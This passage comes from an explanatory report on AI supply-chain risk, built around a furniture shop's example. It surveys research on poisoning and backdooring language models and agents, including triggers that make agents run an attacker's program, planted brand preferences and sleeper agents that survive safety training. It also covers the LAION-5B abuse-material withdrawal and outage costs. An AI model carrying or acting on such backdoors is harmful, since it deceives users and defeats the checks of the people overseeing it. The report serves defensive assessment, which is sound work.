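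The pattern also held for a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The researchers taught this to a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the share of poison between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the same switch from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, with a success rate above 80 per cent. The size of the whole dataset, 1,000 or 100,000 examples, made little difference.

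A likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed varied with how the poison had been spread through the earlier data, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. In one test, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

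### Harmful actions seem to need more poison

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and does limited harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was far smaller than the leading models, and that their result doesn't prove 250 poisoned documents could make a leading model steal data. Their main pretraining experiments also stopped before the safety training that a commercial model receives.

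In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger they tried can occur naturally in the names of a user's folders. Another is a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it.

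| Parameters | Success with the folder name | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the shares of prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt is lower, but a real attacker would often get many attempts. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

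Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison on the largest model. In a single training run with 2,500 short poisoned documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the data, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to make models reliably produce gibberish. The comparison is rough because the agents had gone through much more clean training, but it suggests that an attacker has to plant far more poison to cause a harmful action than to cause nonsense.

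Nobody has published a test like this on a model as large as those leading companies sell. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tried, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. This remains a forecast, because their tests only went up to four billion parameters, far fewer than production models have.

### Damage to general quality

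A successful backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied the opposite case, in which corrupted text makes a model worse at predicting clean text. In their training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. Simple mathematical models of training predict that *a* is 2, so halving ε would cut Δ to a quarter. In the experiments, *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

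The researchers' explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Ignoring these examples loses some of that information, but learning from them gives poison more influence. In a simplified model that the researchers could solve exactly, the best balance depends on how much data there is for each parameter. In one version, halving the poison halves the damage when data is plentiful (*a* = 1) but reduces it by only 29 per cent when it is not (*a* = 0.5).

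This theory measures poison as a share of the training data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents matters. The two are compatible because the theory describes general damage, which extra clean text dilutes, while Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, on which extra clean text has little influence. Both also imply that an ordinary quality test would not reveal 250 poisoned documents, because if *a* is 1, poison at 0.00016 per cent does one 6,250th of the general damage of poison at 1 per cent. Applying the simplified model to real language models still rests on assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not confirmed.

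### How much reaches the user

Developers train a chatbot further before they release it, so a planted opinion has to survive that training to influence users. Graf and colleagues tested whether such opinions survive, using three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one company. They used 40 as poison in pretraining and kept 20 for testing. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the two names swapped.

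The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model preferred the planted brand than a clean model of the same size did. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
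| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

With less poison, the largest model kept a somewhat higher share, 18 to 21 per cent, but the shift was still only two or three points. With 20 test questions per pair, differences that small may be due to chance. The effect in the largest model disappeared when the planted text had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant", and most real comments have no such labels.

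Zhang and colleagues found, less comfortingly, that planted preferences survived clean training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The results may differ because the two studies used different data for the later training. Both studies compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so neither shows how often a customer who asks a chatbot for advice would get the planted answer.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the effect of planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. The false material made up 0.001 per cent of the data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The increase is modest, but this kind of poison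 needs no trigger, so it could affect any patient or doctor who asks about the topic. A hospital that chose between models by their test scores would not notice the poisoning.

Averages can also hide harm to one group of users. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on data that included hostile, stereotyped replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. When about 1 per cent of the data was poisoned, the models' replies to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while their replies to the same requests in Standard American English changed little. A tester would need to score the two dialects separately to detect this.

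### Nightshade and its critics

Nightshade is a tool for artists who don't want AI companies to train image generators on their pictures. It poisons a picture by making small changes that can cause a model to learn a false meaning for a word.

The tool exploits the uneven spread of training data across concepts. An image generator may learn from billions of pictures, but usually only thousands of them show a particular concept. If 5,000 pictures show a sideboard, adding 100 poisoned ones makes them about 2 per cent of the sideboard pictures, but a negligible share of the whole dataset. This fits the finding that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough when there is little clean data on the same subject.

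However, a developer can remove the poison. *LightShed*, a paper presented at a security conference in 2025, describes a program that detected 99.98 per cent of pictures poisoned with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. According to the University of Cambridge, the program learns the typical changes from publicly available poisoned examples and then removes them from a poisoned picture.

Near-perfect detection depends on having such examples. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed failed to remove the changes made by another tool, Mist. Ordinary image models did better overall. People judged that pictures cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the intended subject better than those cleaned by LightShed.

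Nightshade is therefore a weak threat to a developer who cleans every picture, and a stronger one to a small team that downloads a dataset and trains on it directly. The detection rate is also weak evidence of how often a criminal's private method would be caught, because defenders would have no public examples to learn from.

### What passes from one model to another

The shop's image model is a fine-tuned copy of an open base model, so it started with any backdoor the base model contained. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning seems to depend largely on whether the fine-tuning contradicts it.

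Several experiments fit this explanation. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, overwrote the backdoor meant to make Zhang and colleagues' models comply with them. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. At most 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 poisoned examples among 4,500 refusals created a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but clean preference training then disabled it.

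By contrast, ordinary chatbot training doesn't teach a model what to do after a meaningless trigger, and the gibberish backdoor survived. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents also survived. With the folder name as trigger, the largest agent's success rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after a final stage of practice on computer tasks.

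One exception to this explanation, which Souly and colleagues discuss, is the "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in large models that reasoned before answering. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data, so their results may overstate what an outsider could achieve through the public web.

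In the shop's case, fine-tuning on photographs of damaged furniture would probably leave a green-sticker backdoor in place, because few of those photographs would show a sticker. The model's makers could add correctly labelled photographs of undamaged tables with green stickers, but only if they had guessed the trigger.

A model can also inherit behaviour through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights. If the teacher favours one brand in its everyday answers, the student's training data will contain that preference. A backdoor with a rare trigger is less likely to reach the student, because the teacher answers normally without the trigger.

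Suppose a developer uses the shop's image model to label 100,000 photographs for training a student model, and five of them show a green sticker. That is far fewer than the 50 to 90 examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn the language switch. If the trigger were a common object, such as a cardboard box, hundreds of the photographs could show it. Souly and colleagues list distillation as a way to clean a poisoned model. A student built from the same base model as its teacher is a harder case because it may already have the backdoor.

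### Finding and removing a backdoor

Souly and colleagues summarise five kinds of defence for language models:

- **Checking inputs** for strange strings that could be triggers. Real text is full of oddities, so this causes false alarms, and it misses a trigger made of ordinary words.
- **Reconstructing the trigger** by searching for text that sharply changes the model's behaviour, or for suspicious parts of the network.
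- **Altering inputs** slightly so that the trigger no longer works. This can fail if the model responds to the meaning of a phrase and not its exact wording.
- **Retraining** on clean examples, sometimes after removing suspicious parts of the network. This can be ineffective in large models.
- **Inspecting the model** for internal patterns that distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

The summary gives no error rates for these methods. The rates that exist apply to narrow tasks such as LightShed's. Alber and colleagues built a checker that compares a medical model's answers with a database of known biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers, but about a fifth of its warnings were wrong. This kind of checker can only check claims against its database, so it can't help with a brand preference or a refund.

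Screening the training data is harder because poisoned documents are rare. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. In a dataset of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. A developer who only wants safe data could delete every flagged document and lose about a thousandth of the dataset, but an investigator checking for an attack would have to find the 248 poisoned documents among the million clean ones.

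The same filter would leave two or three poisoned documents, far below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker who expected the filter could plant 25,000 documents so that 250 got through.

No filter is known to catch 99 per cent of poison that reads like normal prose. Zhang and colleagues expect that some filters could detect gibberish but would probably miss documents promoting a product. Hu and colleagues used poison that looked like ordinary technical writing. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned a planted response even though the prompt and response never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for them would find nothing.

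Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could measure their own defences by planting harmless backdoors in a training run and checking whether they survive. The shop could ask its supplier whether it has done this, and a "yes" with figures would be more useful than a general assurance that the data is clean.

If nobody can rule out a backdoor, the remaining option is to limit what it can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and restricting its permissions. The shop could require staff approval for large refunds and have staff recheck a random 5 per cent of small ones. If a fraudster made 40 small claims with green stickers, staff would have an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of seeing at least one.

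## Withdrawing a dataset that proves to contain harmful material

The best-documented failure of a shared dataset involves LAION-5B, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2023. Its report, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, traces the images to many kinds of website, including mainstream social media and adult video sites. Nothing suggests that anyone planted them to change a model, so this was contamination rather than poisoning.

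After an attack, a publisher would need to take much the same steps as LAION did. It would have to confirm the problem, notify the people affected, stop distribution, find existing copies, identify the models trained on the data, and decide whether to retrain, correct or withdraw each one.

### Confirming the problem

David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, started the work in September 2023 after a tip. Another researcher had seen suspicious keywords in the captions of a public dataset, according to Fortune (2023).

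The team did not view the pictures. It mainly used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a perceptual hash of each picture and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes three further methods: cryptographic hashes, automatic classifiers and a search for pictures similar to those already found. The researchers reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

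The search produced 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team had examined about 32 million entries, half a per cent of the list, and thought that 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount".

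LAION later checked the whole list against hashes from three sources. It could do this without opening any links because it had computed a hash of every picture in early 2023 to protect against poisoning.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
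| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but the lists overlap, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all, about one in every 2.6 million entries. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper limit and thinks more than half of the links were already dead.

The limit applies only to pictures that these organisations already knew about, and it depends on exact hashes, which miss resized pictures. About 1,400 of Thiel's own hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, possibly for this reason. The true number could be higher, though nothing indicates it is many times higher.

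A search can also produce far too many matches. In 2025, Amazon scanned web pictures and videos before training its models and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible abuse material. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of them, about one in 250, and retracted the rest. The company had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much. The false matches did little harm to the training data because Amazon left out everything the scanner had flagged.

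The false alarms did more harm elsewhere. The original reports didn't show where the pictures came from, so NCMEC could not trace them or have them taken down, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material*. News stories also attributed the surge to AI-generated abuse images, although none of Amazon's reports involved any, as Stanford CIS pointed out. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that Amazon's reporting improved significantly in early 2026. Apart from Amazon's reports, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in AI training data in 2025, so LAION-5B was not an isolated case.

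### Notifying users and stopping distribution

A Bloomberg journalist told LAION of the findings on 19 December 2023, one day before Stanford published them. LAION took down LAION-5B and its known derivatives the day it heard. It complains that Stanford had known for weeks or months, and says that researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the organisation responsible first.

The complaint is reasonable, because people could keep downloading the list while Stanford worked. But LAION had some warning, since 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such material as early as 2021. Stanford was also reporting the pictures' web addresses to organisations that can have the pictures taken down, which protects victims whatever LAION does.

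Telling users was harder because anyone could download the list, so LAION had to rely on a notice on its website urging people to delete or clean their copies. LAION asks people for a name and affiliation before they download the cleaned version, which should make users easier to reach next time.

Taking down a URL-index dataset also leaves the pictures online. About 1,000 of the links still worked more than a year after LAION had assembled the list. Hong and colleagues recount that when a person found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of the dataset's authors replied that the hosting website was responsible. Only the website can delete the picture, but the dataset's publisher can delete the link so that the next developer doesn't download it.

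### Finding the copies

LAION released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. Besides the 2,236 links, it removed 65 million entries that its software rated as almost certainly unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. It also deleted 399 links supplied by Human Rights Watch that might expose private information about children. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, including most adult content.

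LAION could not publish a list of the bad links because it would have served as a directory of abuse images. Instead, it tells people who still have the old dataset to compare it with the new one and delete everything missing from the new one. If the old dataset had 1,000 entries and the new one 970, the owner would delete 30 pictures without learning which one or two were illegal. In the real dataset, the few thousand suspected links are hidden among tens of millions of harmless ones that were also removed.

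This helps only owners who know about the problem and choose to act. After the cleaned version came out, Hugging Face employee yjernite wrote in *Legal issue(s)* that the company's own site appeared to host a copy of the original dataset, and recommended that the uploader update or remove it.

#### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Older datasets suggest that such copies can circulate for years. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of images of people. Two of these, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M (faces) and Duke University's DukeMTMC (video of people on its campus), had disappeared from their official sites in 2019 after criticism of how their makers had gathered the images.

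| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset after withdrawal | Still available on two file-sharing and archive sites | Not found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | Five still available | Two still available |
| Repositories of models trained on it | 20 still available | None found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a 20 per cent sample | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying the sample by five gives roughly 270 uses of the first dataset and 365 of the second in one year after withdrawal. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as minimums, because they could not find every derivative and did not look at use outside published research.

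Most of this use was through derivatives, such as cropped or relabelled versions. A researcher who downloads one may never visit the original dataset's page. Those who did visit would have learned little, because Microsoft's page for MS-Celeb-1M contained only filler text and Duke's page for its own dataset no longer loaded.

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared six datasets that had been withdrawn or partly removed. Only the creators of Tiny Images publicly asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Their notice did not cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets derived from Tiny Images, which remained in use. Three of the six datasets vanished without an explanation on their websites. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft had removed it.

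*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The later study found these four through Google after a search on GitHub itself returned none, so the lower count may reflect the search method more than a drop in the dataset's use.

Text datasets can also keep material that has been officially retracted or corrected. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, and for 79 per cent of a checked sample it did not mention the retraction anywhere. In a dataset of EU law, 95.5 per cent of the errors that could be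 checked were still uncorrected. An AI model did nearly all the reading for this study and people reviewed only a few examples, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone who withdraws a dataset should publish a report with six parts:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and the people at risk;
- a plan for ending access, announcing the change and dealing with derivatives;
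- a way to appeal;
- a timetable;
- rules for access afterwards, for example by researchers or courts;
- a check by conferences that new papers don't use the data.

The last part of the proposal could be the most effective for academic work, because it doesn't depend on researchers finding the notice, but it wouldn't affect a company that never publishes. The proposal had not become normal practice three years later. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) still finds no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and suggests that sites hosting datasets keep a page at the dataset's original location explaining why it was withdrawn.

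#### NudeNet

A case from 2025 shows that contamination can go unnoticed for years. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity-detection software, had been on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the collection contains nearly 680 pictures that the charity knows or suspects to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. That is about one picture in 1,000, a far higher share than in LAION-5B, though the two counts used different definitions.

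The charity sent the site a removal notice, and the identified pictures are no longer available there. Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contains the pictures themselves, so anyone who downloaded it in those six years may still have them.

### Identifying the models

NudeNet also spread more through a classifier trained on it than through the dataset itself. The Canadian Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it or used the classifier. Of the 50 works it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. A recall that contacted only the people who had downloaded the pictures would have missed most of these users.

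Some of the models affected by LAION-5B are easy to identify because their makers disclosed the data. They include early versions of Stable Diffusion and PLIP, a model for medical images of tissue. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) gives PLIP as an example of a risk that users inherit. Other models are harder to identify. The model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may have caused this secrecy. If so, the scrutiny has made it harder to find the models affected the next time a dataset is withdrawn.

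Licences don't solve the problem either. Microsoft allowed MS-Celeb-1M to be used only for non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found that 18 of the 21 repositories containing models trained on it had licences that permit commercial use. A business that read only the model's licence would have had no reason to suspect a restriction.

An assessor should therefore search a dependency map for derivatives and base models as well as the dataset's name. If the dataset appears on the furniture shop's map as "a public list of captioned web pictures", the shop has to ask the model's makers which list they used, which version, and whether they downloaded it before or after the cleaning.

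### Retraining, correcting or withdrawing a model

Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version with little filtering. Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION released its cleaned list, and described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. A few days earlier, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available.

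The removal had little effect on access. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archive copy, kept for purposes such as testing old models, and its main file has the same hash as Runway's original. Many people also had the model on their own computers. TRT World's *AI image-generators conceal dangerous content of child exploitation* quotes Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre as saying in December 2023, "We can't take that back". A company that has recorded the hashes of its model files can at least recognise a withdrawn model under a new name, unless someone has converted or altered the file.

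Retraining on the cleaned list would not necessarily have made the model safe. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says that the abuse images probably had some influence on the model, especially where several copies showed the same victim, but also that a model can combine what it has learned separately about sexual content and about children. Removing a few thousand links would leave that ability in place. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, says it now filters unsafe content before training, which addresses more of the cause. Harmful pictures are much harder to produce with later versions.

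Correcting an existing model with further training costs less than training a new one, but it may not remove everything the model learned from the withdrawn data. Sometimes a regulator decides what happens to the model. Luccioni and colleagues cite a settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and Ever, a photo app that had misled customers about its use of their pictures for face recognition. Ever had to delete both the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models it had built from customers' pictures.

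For a business further down the chain, the decision depends on whether the bad data could affect its own use. Suppose the makers of the shop's image model confirm that they trained it on the original LAION-5B. A few thousand unrelated pictures among billions are very unlikely to change how the model judges a table, or to affect the shop's refunds. The shop may still not want to rely on such a model. It can ask for one trained on the cleaned list, test it on old photographs and then switch.

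If the list instead contained poisoned pictures with green stickers, the shop should stop automatic refunds the same day and then look for a new model, because a recall would not switch off the copy of the model on its server.

### Deliberate poisoning outside the laboratory

Shared datasets have certainly been contaminated, but there is much less evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned one successfully. The cases mentioned so far are evidence of different things.

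| Case | What the evidence shows | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal | People fed bad data to systems that kept learning after release | Proven, but not for a shared training dataset |
| Artists' "NoAI" pictures on ArtStation | Artists openly uploaded them; no study measured an effect on a model | Attempt proven, effect unknown |
| Activists who spread corrupted text | They encourage one another to do it; no report names a damaged model | Effect only claimed |
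| Expired domains in LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M | Carlini and colleagues looked for malicious replacements in 2022 and found none | No known attack |
| The Pravda network | Chatbots have cited its sites; nobody has shown that this came from training | Poisoning suspected |

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites. Critics suspect that it publishes partly to get AI chatbots to read and repeat its claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited leading chatbots and highlighted answers that repeat the network's false stories. Academic researchers have replied that chatbots cite such sites mainly where better sources are missing.

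The two positions are closer than they seem. When a chatbot searches the web for false stories that hardly anyone else has covered, it will find mostly the network's own pages, but when it searches for widely reported events, it will find mostly reliable ones. How often chatbots repeat propaganda in a test therefore depends heavily on the questions, and a high rate on obscure stories doesn't show how often ordinary users see it.

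#### Learned in training or found by search

A chatbot's false answer can come from what the model learned in training or from a page it has just found on the web. Only the first can be data poisoning. A search company can stop showing a bad site within days, but a falsehood learned in training may last until the developer corrects or replaces the model.

An assessor can often tell them apart by asking the same question several times with web search on and then off:

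- If the false claim appears only with search on, the search results are the likely source.
- If it also appears with search off, the model probably learned it, although perhaps from another site that had repeated the story.
- If the story is newer than the model's training data, the model can't have learned it in training.

A link in the answer shows that the chatbot found the page, but the model may have learned the same claim already.

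Gracia's experiments with corrected EU laws illustrate both routes. Five models answered 59 questions without any documents. More than half of the answers gave neither the original text nor the correction, and among the rest, 45 per cent gave the original error. Gracia then showed the models both passages side by side. Without labels, they chose the corrected one 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When labels gave each passage's date and identified the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99 per cent of the time.

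A chatbot that finds a true page and a false one may therefore need a clear sign of which to trust. Official corrections can provide one, but people who run propaganda sites have good reason to make them look like ordinary news sites. The search tool would have to add a warning, for example by checking a list of unreliable sites.

Gracia also found that a language model trained on a collection that included the uncorrected laws was no more likely to prefer the errors than the model it was built from. So although the errors were in the data and other models repeated them, Gracia could not show that the data was the cause. Similarly, finding the Pravda network's pages in a training dataset and its claims in a chatbot's answers would not prove poisoning. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the network's pages and one without, and ask both the same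 questions with search switched off.

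## Rating the risk for one organisation and for an economy

The furniture shop can't fix every weakness on its dependency map, so it needs to know which to spend money on first. It can start by asking the same five questions about each dependency. The table gives the answers for three of them.

| Question | Model API | Courier's tracking system | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to fail? | About 83 hours a year at the Claude API's spring 2026 rate | Unknown | Unknown for poisoning; the shop's own records cover server breakdowns |
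| What stops or goes wrong? | The assistant stops, and the checkout may stop too | The assistant can't find parcels | The shop pays false claims, or photographs wait for staff |
| How soon would someone notice? | Within minutes, from the log | Within minutes, if the log tests an order lookup | Perhaps never, if the model has a backdoor |
| How quickly can the shop replace the supplier? | Seconds with a tested backup, days without one | Months, because the shop would have to change courier | The same day with staff, weeks with another model |
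| What else fails at the same time? | Other services behind the same delivery network or in the same cloud region | Order lookups by every backup model | Other products built on the same base model |

The shop can then grade each dependency. Suppose it could absorb a sudden loss of $10,000 but not much more:

- High: the shop can't show that its chance of losing more than $10,000 in one failure is below 1 in 50 a year.
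- Medium: it can show this, but ordinary failures cost more each year than a remedy would.
- Low: it can show this, and no remedy would pay for itself.

Large companies also struggle with the question of replacement. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, surveyed firms in 2026 about their use of AI. Many firms described their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81 per cent relied on contracts and the supplier's own assurances for their most important bought-in AI systems. The FCA now expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallbacks and know whether they rely on a single model,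 according to The Paypers' summary of the guidance, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

### What outages cost the shop

At the 99.05 per cent availability that Uptime Institute gave for the Claude API in spring 2026, the service would be down for about 83 hours a year. If a fallback covers nine-tenths of that time, the shop would have no working assistant for about 8 hours a year.

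yearly loss = hours down × share of that time without a fallback × loss per hour

Suppose an hour without the assistant costs $100 in lost sales and extra staff time, and the fallback costs $2,880 a year to maintain. Each later row of the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Yearly loss without fallback | Yearly loss with fallback | Gain after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $8,320 | $830 | $4,610 |
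| Availability is 99.5% | $4,380 | $440 | $1,060 |
| The fallback covers only half the time | $8,320 | $4,160 | $1,280 |
| An hour costs $30 | $2,500 | $250 | −$630 |
| An hour costs $1,000 | $83,220 | $8,320 | $72,020 |
| The provider counted every outage at 30% of its length | $27,740 | $2,770 | $22,090 |

The loss per hour is the least certain of these numbers. The shop can estimate it by comparing its sales and staff hours during past outages with the same hours in other weeks.

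The $100 is also an average over day and night, so it understates the loss at busy times. With 1,000 questions a week, the shop gets about six an hour, but on the first day of the sale it gets 1,800 an hour. If losses rise in line with questions, an hour's outage on that day costs about $30,000, more than three times the starting estimate for the whole year. Over ten busy hours, the chance of such an outage is roughly 1 in 10 without a backup and 1 in 100 with one, assuming that outages last about an hour and are no more common at busy times.

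The API therefore gets a high risk grade until the shop has a backup that can handle the sale's traffic. The grade then falls to low, because a third provider would cost more than the remaining $830 a year.

Losing the courier's tracking is less dangerous. If parcels account for half the questions, a day without tracking costs about $1,200, so the fault would have to last more than eight days to cost $10,000. Few customers ask about parcels on the first day of a sale. A medium grade seems right, since a cheap remedy, such as a phone number for the courier, would probably pay for itself.

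### Why poisoning needs scenarios

The same calculation doesn't work for poisoning because nobody knows how often it happens. Suppose a green-sticker backdoor would cost the shop $5,700. The expected annual loss is $570 if the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 a year, but less than a cent if it is 1 in a million. The shop has no evidence for choosing between these probabilities, so the result would only reflect its guess.

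The absence of known attacks isn't enough to estimate how often datasets are poisoned. If someone had thoroughly examined 300 randomly chosen datasets and found no poison, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 1 per cent (3 ÷ 300). The 2022 search by Carlini and colleagues was far too narrow to support such a figure.

In a scenario, the shop instead assumes the attack has happened and works out what would limit the damage. Suppose each false claim is worth $300, and staff recheck a random share of claims before payment. They switch off automatic refunds as soon as they find a false one.

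| Share of claims rechecked | False claims paid before discovery, on average | Average loss | Chance of losing more than $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | $5,700 | 17% |
| 20% | 4 | $1,200 | 0.05% |

If the shop rechecks 5 per cent of claims, the image model gets a high risk grade, because the shop can't show that an attack is unlikely. If it rechecks 20 per cent, a loss above $10,000 is very unlikely, even if the model is poisoned and a fraudster knows the trigger. The shop can therefore lower the grade without knowing how common poisoning is. If it receives 20 claims a day, it has to check three more photographs a day.

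Other scenarios call for different precautions:

- The publisher withdraws the dataset behind the image model, and the shop stops using the model for two weeks. At 20 photographs a day and five minutes each, staff need about 23 hours to review them. The shop should know in advance who would do this.
- The assistant has learned to favour one mattress brand. A shift of three percentage points would change six recommendations in 200, too few to notice in the sales figures. The shop could test for it by asking the same questions with the brand names swapped.

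### Mistakes that make a rating too low

Some assessment forms give credit for the number of suppliers, so a shop with two model providers scores better than a shop with one. That score can be badly wrong, because even a few shared causes of failure can account for most of the time when both providers are down. The shop should list each shared component once, such as a delivery network or the courier's tracking system, along with everything that would stop if it failed.

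Another mistake is to score an unknown answer as zero, because a supplier can then improve its score by not answering. Suppose a form has five questions, each scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (dangerous), and a supplier gets 3 on three of them but refuses to answer the other two. If the shop enters zeros for those two, the average is 1.8. If it enters fives until the supplier replies, the average is 3.8.

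Multiplying likelihood by damage causes a different problem, because a rare disaster (likelihood 1 × damage 5) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1), although only the disaster could close the business.

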